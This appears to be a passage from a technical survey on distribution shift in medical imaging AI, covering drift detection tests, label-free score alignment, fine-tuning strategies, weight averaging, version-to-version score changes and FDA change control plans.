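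A developer who wants to know about updates should count updates instead of hospitals. Five past updates would form a sample of five, provided the next update is similar in kind. That is a strong assumption, since updates to the same machine can change quite different things.

### Whether a shifted test set solves the problem

The two-distributions argument concerned only data from P. One could object that the limit no longer applies once the developer also tests on images from other hospitals, images from later years and artificially altered images.

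Each of these tests covers only a shift that somebody has named or already has data on. Adding more tests means the developer has measured the model under more conditions, but the results don't determine how it will perform under a condition nobody has tested. If the kidney researchers had first tested their model at three other hospitals that all stored JPEGs, they would have learned nothing about how it performs on PNGs.

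A shifted test set also stops being a fair test once the developer uses it to choose a model. Suppose 20 models would each be right 80% of the time at a new hospital, and the developer tests them on 100 images from there. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of them will typically score about 87% by chance. Choosing that model for release also makes the hospital part of the development data, so it is no longer exchangeable with hospitals that played no role in the choice. Kwong and colleagues tried several repairs on the data from their first silent trial, which made the repaired score a little suspect, but they correctly collected new data for the second.

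The counter-reply is that accuracy across a varied set of named shifts may still be evidence about unnamed ones. A model that stays accurate across new hospitals, file formats and levels of brightness probably relies on the patient's anatomy, since few other cues would stay the same through all of those changes. The next software update won't change the anatomy either. The argument requires only that the next shift leave the same features intact, whether or not the developer listed it.

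The results of Rafferty and Rajan allow a rough check of whether performance under one shift predicts performance under another. If it does, the network that does best on one external collection should often do best on a second. Each of the four training sets has three external collections, which gives twelve pairs of collections in all. The same network came first on both collections in three of the twelve pairs. With seven networks, chance alone would give between one and two such pairs on average. The network with the best internal score was the best on an external collection in only one of twelve cases.

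This is weak support for the counter-reply, and with one seed per network it could be luck. Miller and colleagues' suggestion that similar shifts produce similar patterns also supports it, but they found no clear line in their only medical dataset. Using the base rate from the review by Yu and colleagues, a developer with no other information might put the chance of losing 0.10 or more at a new hospital at roughly one in four. That figure describes changes of hospital, and there is no comparable review of software updates.

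Testing under many named shifts is therefore worthwhile, mainly because it exposes bad models. A model that fails under three of ten known shifts is a risky choice if an unforeseen one occurs. A model that passes all ten is less risky, but how much less depends on whether the unforeseen shift resembles them, which the ten results can't show.

### General-purpose language models

A developer of a mammography model can list the hospitals, machines and software versions currently in use, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model, which may receive legal questions, computer programs and medical complaints. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut argues that training cannot cover every situation such systems will encounter, partly because some don't exist at the time of training. Liu and colleagues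 note that large language models still produce inappropriate content under distribution shift, despite substantial work to prevent it.

Testers also have trouble establishing that a question is held out. A hospital can check whether a patient was in its training set, but most developers of large language models don't publish their training data, as Plaut points out, so an outside tester can't check whether it included a question or a close copy. Writing new questions after the training data were collected solves part of this problem, but the new questions may still closely resemble old ones. Some users also search for prompts that get past a model's refusals, and Plaut counts these as a distribution shift too. Such prompts are not exchangeable with those in past tests, because users choose them for defeating the safeguards that passed those tests.

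## Detecting a shift and recalibrating without retraining

A hospital can detect a shift by monitoring the model's accuracy or the distribution of its inputs and outputs. Accuracy is what matters to patients, but measuring it requires labels. Monitoring inputs and outputs requires only the images and scores the hospital already has, so it can raise an alarm within days or weeks, but the alarm doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate.

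### Waiting for labels

In cancer screening, a biopsy result arrives only after the AI has analysed the image, and confirming that a woman was healthy took three years in Scotland. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) notes that in other fields, outcomes may follow days, weeks or months later. A hospital could pay radiologists to regularly label a sample of images, but *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) describes this as difficult in practice.

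Faster labels would only partly help in screening, because cancer is rare. Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a month, 8 of whom have cancer. A model with 90% sensitivity would miss about one cancer a month, and a model with 70% sensitivity would miss two or three. Staff would probably need several months to distinguish that difference from chance.

*TRIAGE* therefore recommends watching substitutes, such as the distribution of predicted risks, the model's confidence and summary statistics of the inputs. It combines these with periodic checks on newly collected patient data.

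### A two-sample test, step by step

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this test.

1. Take 200 images from before the suspected change and 200 recent ones.
2. Run each image through the model and record either its outputs or its features, which are the numbers the network computes internally before it produces an output.
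3. Measure the distance between the two sets. With one score per image, this could simply be the difference between the two averages.
4. Pool the 400 images, deal them at random into two groups of 200, and measure the distance again. Do this 999 times.
5. Count the shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. Raise an alarm if it is below 0.05.

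For example, suppose the average score was 30 before and is 36 now, and 11 of the 999 shuffles give a difference of at least 6 points. The p-value is 0.012, so the hospital gets an alarm. If nothing had changed, the real split into old and new images would be like any other shuffle, so its difference would be among the largest 5% only about 5% of the time.

Comparing averages does not detect a change in which some scores rise and others fall by the same amount. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. If 60% of the old scores and 45% of the new ones are below 20, the gap at 20 is 15 percentage points.

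For features, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Badea and colleagues approximated in their test. It relies on a measure of similarity, k, which is 1 for two images with identical features and falls towards 0 as they become more different:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each period and 0.5 between the periods, MMD² is 0.2. If old and new images are as similar to each other as to images from their own period, MMD² is zero.

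With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a hospital that ran the test every week would expect two or three false alarms a year even without any shift. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) describes a common alternative, the control chart, which plots a summary such as the average score over time and raises an alarm when the summary leaves its normal range. A wider range reduces false alarms but delays detecting real changes.

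### How many images detection requires

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated shifts using 130,486 retinal photographs from California. Their most successful method trains a second network to distinguish old images from new ones. If this network does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two sets probably differ. The table shows how often the method detected each shift after training on 1,000 images from each set.

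| Patients or images after the shift | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with another eye disease | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Only images of the lowest acceptable quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Only patients from one ethnic group | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Only women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detection rates for the change to women only are close to the false-alarm rate of 5%, so the method effectively could not detect it. Training the second network on 30,000 images raised the rate to 79%. Missing this shift would have done little harm, because the diagnostic model's sensitivity was 66% both in women and overall. Ethnicity mattered more, since sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

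The wait is also longer than the numbers of test images suggest, because the 1,000 training images must come from after the shift too. A clinic that takes 50 photographs a day would need 30 days to collect enough for the last column. Koch and colleagues also ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the diagnostic model's outputs. These tests don't require the extra training, but they detected fewer of the subtle shifts.

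Kore and colleagues worked with 239,235 chest X-rays taken in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. They replaced part of a typical sample with images of men and tested for a difference. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected the change once they had replaced 40% of the sample. With 500 images, it did not detect the change even at 50%. With 4,000 images, the test could also detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain this difference between age groups.

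Kore and colleagues' data also included a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19. A test that combined features and outputs detected it after a delay, while the average AUC of the hospital's model hardly changed. They conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. But the stable AUC could also mean that the pandemic barely affected how well the model ranked patients, so it is unclear whether detecting the shift would have protected anyone.

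A change of equipment can be easier to detect. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* monitored a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The test gave a p-value of 0.41 without a shift and below 0.001 after a switch to another manufacturer's machines. The model's AUC also fell, so the alarm was useful.

### Harmless alarms and missed failures

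Monitoring a model's features detects different shifts than monitoring its outputs. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the two methods on mammograms, using a model that assesses breast density. When they changed the mix of scanners, output monitoring detected 25% of the shifts with 250 examinations, while feature monitoring detected at least 80% with any trained network. Output monitoring was better at detecting a change in disease prevalence, which directly affects how many patients receive high scores.

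Many of the changes that feature monitoring detects are harmless. The last layer combines the features into outputs, and some changes in the features cancel out. For example, if an output is the first feature minus the second, adding 5 to both features leaves the output the same. Badea and colleagues made such changes at three strengths in each of two chest X-ray models. Feature monitoring raised an alarm in all six cases, output monitoring raised none, and no diagnosis changed.

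They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and brightness. Feature monitoring raised an alarm for 97% of the combinations of model and alteration, and output monitoring for 52%. They then tried to use each signal to predict how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes) had worsened. The change in the average predicted probability worked best, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a simple guess that ignored the monitoring. But it was worse than a simple guess at predicting a fall in AUC, so no signal was best for every kind of harm.

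The alterations were artificial, and the two models had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.75. Harmless changes also triggered feature alarms for two other networks that exceeded this minimum. Badea and colleagues recommend responding to a feature alarm by checking the scanner settings, image processing and mix of machines. They would withdraw or recalibrate a model only with further evidence from its outputs or from labels.

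Output monitoring can also miss a serious failure. In the scanner-mark example, moving the marking scanner to a clinic for healthy people would raise the mark model's error from 10% to 90%. But half of the images would have the mark before and after the move, so the model would still classify half of the patients as sick. A test on its outputs would therefore find no change. A test on features might detect the shift, because marks and lesions would no longer appear together.

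Neither method helps if the images stay the same but their relation to the outcome changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before COVID-19 vaccines were available, which would overestimate the risk of death once most patients were vaccinated. If their X-rays looked like those of earlier patients, only the outcomes would reveal the error.

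### Why the remedy depends on the kind of shift

Suppose the average score of a pneumonia model rises. If pneumonia has become more common, the model's probabilities are now too low, because they still reflect the old prevalence. The standard correction for a predicted probability p is

p′ = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)),

where w₁ is the new prevalence divided by the old one, and w₀ is the same ratio for the share of healthy patients. If prevalence has risen from 3% to 20%, a prediction of 10% becomes 47%.

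If a new scanner caused the rise instead, the scores are already too high. A method that estimates prevalence from the scores would wrongly indicate that pneumonia had become more common, and the correction would raise the scores further. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on Spanish chest X-rays. The correction restored the model's calibration after a simulated rise in prevalence from 3% to 20%. When they instead increased one scanner's share of the images from 40% to 90%, the correction made calibration much worse.

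*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying the kind of shift. It requires a labelled reference set from before the shift, unlabelled new images, the deployed model and an encoder, a network that summarises each image as a list of features. The encoder was trained on unlabelled everyday photographs, so a hospital wouldn't need to train one.

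1. Compare the old and new images by both the model's outputs and the encoder's features. If neither differs significantly, report no shift.
2. If there is a difference, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, assuming that sick and healthy patients look the same as before.
3. Resample the reference set to match that prevalence. For example, if 80 of 2,000 reference patients are sick and the estimate is 20%, keep the 80 and choose 320 healthy patients at random.
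4. Compare the features of the adjusted reference set with those of the new images. If they no longer differ, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
5. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again. If adjusting the prevalence removed a difference in outputs, report both kinds of shift. Otherwise, report only a change in the images.

With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of changes in the images, on average across chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. When prevalence and the proportion of women changed together, it was right 75% of the time. The researchers created all these shifts by resampling existing datasets, so the method could perform differently on natural shifts.

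The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new population, because both change the images. A hospital can often settle this by checking the image headers, as the Scottish researchers did. Step 2 creates a harder problem, because it assumes what the method is meant to find out. If a scanner raises everyone's scores, the estimated prevalence rises too, and adjusting for it may remove the difference in outputs. The method would then report a change in both prevalence and the images, when only the images had changed. In the earlier bright-spot example, two different shifts produced identical unlabelled images, so no method of this kind could always identify the right shift.

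A hospital that identifies such a shift may have trouble warning others. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) notes that MAUDE, the US database of problems with medical devices, offers no way to report a covariate shift.

### Unsupervised prediction alignment

If new equipment has changed the scores but not the ranking of patients, a hospital can correct the scores without labels. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, call their method for this unsupervised prediction alignment. The team included staff from Kheiron, the maker of Mia. The method replaces each new score with the old score that had the same rank. If F_old(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of old and new scores at or below s, the corrected score is

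g(s) = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)).

Suppose a clinic recalls women who score 50 or more, and a software update changes the distribution of scores as follows.

| Share of women who score below this value | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 70 |
| 99% | 80 | 90 |

The method maps 30 to 20, 70 to 50 and 90 to 80, and draws straight lines between these points. A new score of 60 is three quarters of the way from 30 to 70, so it becomes the score three quarters of the way from 20 to 50, which is 42.5. Without the correction, the clinic would recall about 30% of women, because a new score of 80 is halfway between the 50% and 90% points. With the correction, it recalls 10%, as before. In practice the method uses many more than three points.

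For this one decision, the clinic could instead have moved the threshold from 50 to 70, but correcting every score preserves the meaning of the other scores. In the study, the average gap between predicted probabilities and the observed frequency of cancer was 0.13 on the original scanner and 0.29 on an unfamiliar one. After alignment, the gap on the unfamiliar scanner fell to 0.14.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on mammograms and chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on images from a Hologic scanner. They then tested the network on three unfamiliar scanners, using 1,000 unlabelled cases from each for the alignment. They measured the result with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

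| Scanner | Youden's index before alignment | Youden's index after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The method more than doubled the index on the Giotto scanner. There was little to recover on the other two scanners, but the unfamiliar images had upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three, and alignment largely restored it. The index doesn't measure this balance, since a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70% gives the same index as 80% for both.

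About 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough for good results when the researchers used all 3,221 reference cases from the old one. With 500 new cases, 1,000 reference cases were enough. By comparison, Kheiron received 16,204 labelled screens to set its first local threshold in Scotland.

The method can also run continuously, with a separate correction for each scanner. In a simulation, the researchers sharpened the images to imitate a software update and recomputed the correction each week from the previous two weeks of cases. The balance between sensitivity and specificity recovered quickly. But in the first week after such an update, the correction can't help because it uses only images from before the update, and in the second week half of its images are still from before. The researchers suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that staff can check for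 other causes.

### When alignment makes the errors worse

Alignment assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. Suppose a model separates sick and healthy patients perfectly and flags 100 of 1,000 patients, all of them sick. Then 200 of the next 1,000 patients have the disease. Without alignment, the model would correctly flag all 200. Alignment forces the share of flagged patients back to 10%, so the model misses 100 sick patients.

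This problem is smaller in screening, where few people have the disease. At a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, doubling the share of women with cancer from 1% to 2% raises the recall rate only from 10.7% to 11.4%, so matching the old distribution would cancel a fairly small change. A hospital that knows the new prevalence can also resample the reference set to match it before aligning the scores. If the hospital doesn't know why the scores have changed, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction.

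Alignment also can't repair a damaged ranking. It never moves a lower-scoring patient above a higher-scoring one, so the AUC stays the same. In its first silent trial, the kidney model in Toronto gave nearly every image the same score, so no correction could have separated the obstructed kidneys from the others. A partial loss of ranking is harder to notice. On the Philips machines in Switzerland, the AI still found six fewer cancers than the human readers after the researchers chose the best threshold for those machines.

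Automatic alignment may even hide such a loss. The rise in Mia's recall rate showed that something had changed, but alignment keeps the rate near its old level even if the model now recalls the wrong women. The hospital should therefore monitor the original scores as well as the corrected ones, and test the ranking on labelled cases that include enough patients with the disease. If the ranking has deteriorated, the hospital may be able to restore the old image format, as the kidney researchers did. Otherwise, the developer has to update the model's weights.

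## Fine-tuning and retraining after a shift, and what they cost

A developer who has to change a model's weights needs labelled images from after the shift, and the number needed depends partly on how much of the model changes. Besides the cost of labels and computing, somebody has to test the new version and possibly get it approved again. Patients may also receive wrong results while the developer gathers the labels, and the new model may do worse on other images.

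### Which layers to change

A neural network processes an image in layers. The early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and textures, and the last layer combines the resulting features into a score. The developer has four main options, listed from cheapest to most expensive.

| Option | What changes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the last layer | how the network weighs its existing features | a small labelled set of new images |
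| Fine-tune some layers | one block of layers, while the rest stay frozen | a small labelled set, with some images held out to find the best block |
| Fine-tune all layers | every weight, starting from its current value | a larger labelled set, because so many weights can easily overfit a small one |
| Retrain on old and new data together | every weight | labelled new images and the original training data |

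In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the first three options on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in which the new images come from another hospital. They trained a network on images from the original hospitals, fine-tuned different parts of it on a small labelled set from the new hospital, and measured accuracy on held-out images from that hospital. They did the same with satellite images, where the years and regions differed.

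| Part fine-tuned | Accuracy at the new hospital | Accuracy on the new satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| All layers | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer, the first in the network | 95.6% | 36.0% |

At the new hospital, fine-tuning only the first layer worked best. The hospitals' images differ mainly in lighting and colour, so the network had to adjust how it processed pixels, but what it had learned about tumours still applied. Fine-tuning every layer on a small dataset risked damaging the layers that already worked. In a related experiment with artificially corrupted photographs, the advantage of tuning only the early layers shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

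A simple network shows why the last layer is sometimes the wrong place to make the repair. Suppose the network computes its output as

f(x) = v · φ(Bx),

where B contains the weights of the first layer, v those of the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. A software update transforms every image x into Ax, where A is a change that can be reversed. If the developer replaces B with BA⁻¹, the network computes v · φ(BA⁻¹Ax) = v · φ(Bx), exactly as before.

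Suppose the update swaps black and white, as in the emergency department images at Mount Sinai. If pixel values are centred on zero, A reverses their signs. Features that used to be positive become negative, and φ sets them all to zero. Retraining the last layer then fails completely, because no choice of v can recover information from zeros. Retraining the last layer does work for annotation shift. If a hospital adopts a grading scale that doubles every grade, doubling v is enough.

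Lee and colleagues also derived how many labels the first-layer repair needs in an idealised linear network. If the new images vary in d directions in which the old ones did not, more than 10d ln(2/δ) labelled images are enough with probability at least 1 − δ. For five new directions and 95% probability, that is about 185 images. The number depends on how many new directions the update introduced, not on the size of the images. A developer can't readily count these directions for a real update, so the formula is more useful for explaining why small datasets can suffice than for planning data collection.

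Choosing which layer to tune is difficult in practice. Tuning the embedding layer gave the best result at the new hospital but barely helped with the satellite images. Automatic rules for choosing layers could beat fine-tuning every layer, but not the best choice by hand. The researchers made that choice by comparing accuracy on labelled images from after the shift.

Updating the weights without labels is riskier, and a clinic that doesn't check the result against labels could end up with a useless model. Lee and colleagues tested a method that adjusts a network so that its predictions become more confident and more consistent across altered copies of the same image. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the unadjusted network was right 46.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 1.8% when the method changed all the layers and kept its changes from one image to the next. It rose to 49.0% when the method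 changed only the first block.

### A retinal scan system meets a second scanner

The best-documented medical example of an inexpensive repair comes from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage system that reads optical coherence tomography scans, which use near-infrared light to produce a three-dimensional image of the retina.

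1. A segmentation network labels every point in the scan as one of 15 types, including healthy tissue, signs of disease such as fluid, and artefacts such as a blink.
2. A classification network receives this map, without the original scan, and recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only.

The segmentation network learned from 877 scans on which ophthalmologists had outlined the tissues by hand. They marked only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, so the total work was equivalent to marking 21 complete scans. The classification network learned from 14,884 scans with known diagnoses and referral decisions.

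All of these scans came from one type of Topcon scanner. The researchers then tested the system on scans from a Heidelberg Engineering device, which they had chosen partly because its images look very different. Their higher contrast made some structures more visible, the segmentation network labelled these structures as additional layers of the retina, and nearly half of the referrals were wrong.

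To fix this, the team collected 152 Heidelberg scans with 527 hand-marked slices and retrained the segmentation network on these and the 877 Topcon scans. They left the classification network unchanged.

| Scanner | New scans used for retraining | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Topcon | none | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| Heidelberg | none | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
| Heidelberg | 152 | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |
| Zeiss | none | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |
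| Zeiss | 6 | 6 of 61 (9.8%) |

The improvement on Heidelberg scans is far too large to be chance, and it comes from testing both versions of the system on the same patients. But 4 errors in 116 are compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 9%, so the result doesn't show that the system became better on Heidelberg scans than on Topcon ones. The improvement on Zeiss scans amounts to four patients, which suggests that a handful of scans can help but gives little indication of how much.

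The figure of 152 scans also understates the labelling. The team used another 112 labelled Heidelberg scans to choose the network's settings and 116 more to test it, so adapting and testing the network took 380 labelled scans from the new device. The researchers also gave each scanner its own input layers so that the network could convert both kinds of scan into a common form. During training, they showed it 2.5 Heidelberg samples for every Topcon sample, because the new scans would otherwise have been a small minority.

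Retraining took little work mainly because the developers had designed the classification network to take only a tissue map as input before anyone tested the Heidelberg device. A swollen retina should produce the same map on any scanner, so they could reuse what the network had learned from 14,884 scans.

De Fauw and colleagues also built a conventional system that went straight from the scan to the referral, and its error rate on Topcon scans was 5.5% too. Nobody could have told from held-out accuracy which design would be easier to repair. Repairing the single-stage version would probably have required new scans with referral decisions, although the researchers did not measure how many. They acknowledge that the two-stage design works only if the map contains everything needed for the diagnosis. In some fields, the relevant information may be in fine texture that a map of tissue types discards.

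### Errors while the labels come in

While it gathers labels, the clinic has to keep using the faulty model or do without it. An eye clinic that scans 20 patients a day on the new Heidelberg device would need 19 working days to collect 380 scans. At an error rate of 46.6%, the old system would give about 177 of those patients a wrong referral, compared with about 21 at its usual error rate.

The clinic could switch the system off and let doctors make the decisions. Five retina specialists, who also had clinical notes and a photograph of the retina, made between two and four errors on the same 116 Heidelberg patients. Switching it off would therefore be safe as long as the clinic still had enough specialists, which it might not if it had reduced its staff because of the AI.

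The wait for labels depends heavily on the kind of label. An ophthalmologist can outline tissues as soon as the new scanner produces an image, because the scan contains everything needed. But establishing the final diagnosis for the test set required full patient records. In mammography, a radiologist cannot reliably tell from the image which women have cancer, and confirming that a woman is healthy can take years.

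### Accuracy lost on other images

Training on new data can erase some of what a network learned from old data, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters whenever old and new equipment run side by side. In Grampian, for example, a model fine-tuned only on images from the upgraded machines could have become worse on images from the machine that never received the upgrade.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured a loss of this kind in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify photographs "zero-shot", without training on the specific task, by matching them to category names. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its accuracy on artworks and other renditions of the same objects from 89.0% to 79.8%, and on a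 collection of difficult photographs from 77.7% to 65.4%.

A hospital can avoid forgetting by keeping the old model for the old machines and using the image headers to send each scan to the right model, but it then has two models to monitor and maintain. The developer can instead retrain on old and new data together, as De Fauw and colleagues did, if it still has the old data and permission to use them.

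Neither solution covers equipment that isn't in either dataset. A fine-tuned model may work well on the scanner it was tuned for and on the previous one, but be less robust to the next. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, tested this with networks that had already learned general features from large image collections. They trained either the last layer or all the layers for a new task, then tested the networks on ten shifted datasets. They also tried training the last layer first and then the whole network.

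| What they trained | Average accuracy on data like the new training data | Average accuracy after a further shift |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would train all the layers rather than just the last one, and would lose about 7 percentage points after the next shift.

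A small example shows how this can happen. Let m and c be the strength of two signs of cancer on a mammogram, a mass and a cluster of calcium deposits, and let the correct score be m + c. The network computes

score = v(b₁m + b₂c),

where b₁ and b₂ belong to an early layer and v is the last layer. Earlier training has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, which is ideal. The developer adds a new last layer, starting at v = 0, and trains on a small set of images that happen to contain masses but no calcium deposits.

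If only the last layer can change, v rises to 1 and both signs receive the correct score. If all the weights can change, training adjusts v and b₁ together until their product is 1, ending at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27 if the steps are small. Masses then receive the correct score, but b₂ is still 1 because no training image contained calcium deposits, so the network scores the deposits 21% too low. A held-out set without calcium deposits would show no error.

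Training the last layer first solves the problem in this example. By the time the other weights are free to change, v is already 1 and no error remains. Real features are never ideal, so fine-tuning still changes them somewhat. In an experiment with photographs of animals, the two-step method altered the network's features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The two methods use similar amounts of computing, because training the last layer is fast.

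Tuning all the layers was still better than tuning only the last one when the new training data and the shifted data were nearly alike (92.3% compared with 82.7% on a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set), or when the original features were poor. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether stopping training earlier would help. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point, tuning only the last layer was better by about 6 points on average.

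A hospital updating an existing model starts with a trained last layer, not one set to zero or random values, so the mechanism in the example should be weaker. But Wortsman and colleagues also started from a last layer that worked, and CLIP still lost accuracy under shift.

### Averaging the old and the new weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a remarkably simple way to limit the loss. They took each weight in the original model and the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned model and averaged them:

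θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new.

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the coming shift.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model did better than both the old model and the fine-tuned one on both measures. This is surprising, because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces one that does no better than guessing. Averaging seems to work here because fine-tuning starts from the old model and doesn't move far from it. The two models also make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of image it handles better. Running the averaged model takes no extra compute,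 and a developer can try several values of α without training again.

The same experiments show why a developer can't find a robust model just by tuning the training settings. Two settings whose scores differed by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet differed by as much as 8 points under shift. The held-out score did not reveal this difference, as with D'Amour's identical training runs.

Later work has not settled how well these methods preserve robustness. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) argues that existing methods that restrain the weights during fine-tuning do not achieve both robustness and good accuracy on the new task. It proposes restraining the model's outputs instead and reports improvements across several versions of CLIP. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that none of the robust fine-tuning methods it considered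 beat the original zero-shot model under distribution shift, which is less encouraging than the table above. It also notes that low-rank adaptation, a popular way to save computing by training only a small number of added weights, can lose accuracy even under modest shifts.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) adds another method and compares it with several others, including one that trains the model to match predictions made with a running average of its own weights. Averaging has also been used in language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged the weights of early and late versions of models fine-tuned on reasoning problems. The averaged models kept the late versions' accuracy on the first answer and recovered the early versions' variety of answers, which raises the chance that at least one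 of several attempts is correct.

Most of this evidence comes from everyday photographs and from models originally trained on very broad data. A mammography model is trained on far fewer kinds of image, so it may have less robustness to lose, and averaging may recover less. A developer could check this with little extra work by averaging the weights from before and after an update and testing the averaged model on images from a scanner left out of both training sets.

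### Scores that change between versions

A new version can be better on average and still cause problems for its users. Transpara, a commercial mammography AI, scores each examination from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the manufacturer calibrated it so that roughly 10% of examinations receive each score. Clinics can base their routines on these scores, for example by having one radiologist instead of two read the low-scoring examinations.

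In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the model on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from between 2009 and 2018.

| Measure | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |

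The newer version gave the top score to 47 more of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but it did no better on interval cancers, where an AI could add most to radiologists' work. The change would help a clinic that uses the AI to prioritise examinations, though it might not help one that wants to find more of the cancers its radiologists miss.

Totals can also hide changes for individual women. The 89 interval cancers that scored 10 under the new version may not all be among the 90 that scored 10 under the old one. If a woman's score rises from 7 to 10 between two visits, her radiologist needs to know whether her breast has changed or the software has. Rerunning the old image through the new version would show which, provided the clinic still has the image and the software can process it.

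Evidence about one version of an AI product may not apply to another. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, used Transpara 1.7.3, while MASAI, a large Swedish trial, had tested version 1.7.0. The German study relied on the manufacturer's statement that both versions contain the same algorithm. A clinic can't tell from the version number alone whether an update changed the model or only the software around it.

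### Testing and approving the new version

The developer has to test the new version on labelled images that were not used in the retraining, and this can take more new data than the retraining itself. De Fauw and colleagues had calculated that they needed 553 patients to measure sensitivity and specificity to within about 5 percentage points. They tested 997 on the original scanner but only 116 on the Heidelberg device. Screening requires many more people because cancer is rare. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points takes about 138 cancers, and finding that many at Grampian's rate would mean screening around 17,000 women.

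A medical model may also need new approval. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires another submission to the FDA. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the developer submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can later make the changes it covers without a new submission.

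The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the developer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with criteria the new version must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the developer will control those risks

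A developer could, for example, plan to retrain the segmentation part of its model whenever a new scanner appears, and specify in advance how many scans it will collect and what error rate it will accept. It doesn't have to predict which software update will cause trouble. But a repair outside the plan, such as replacing the whole network, could require a new submission.

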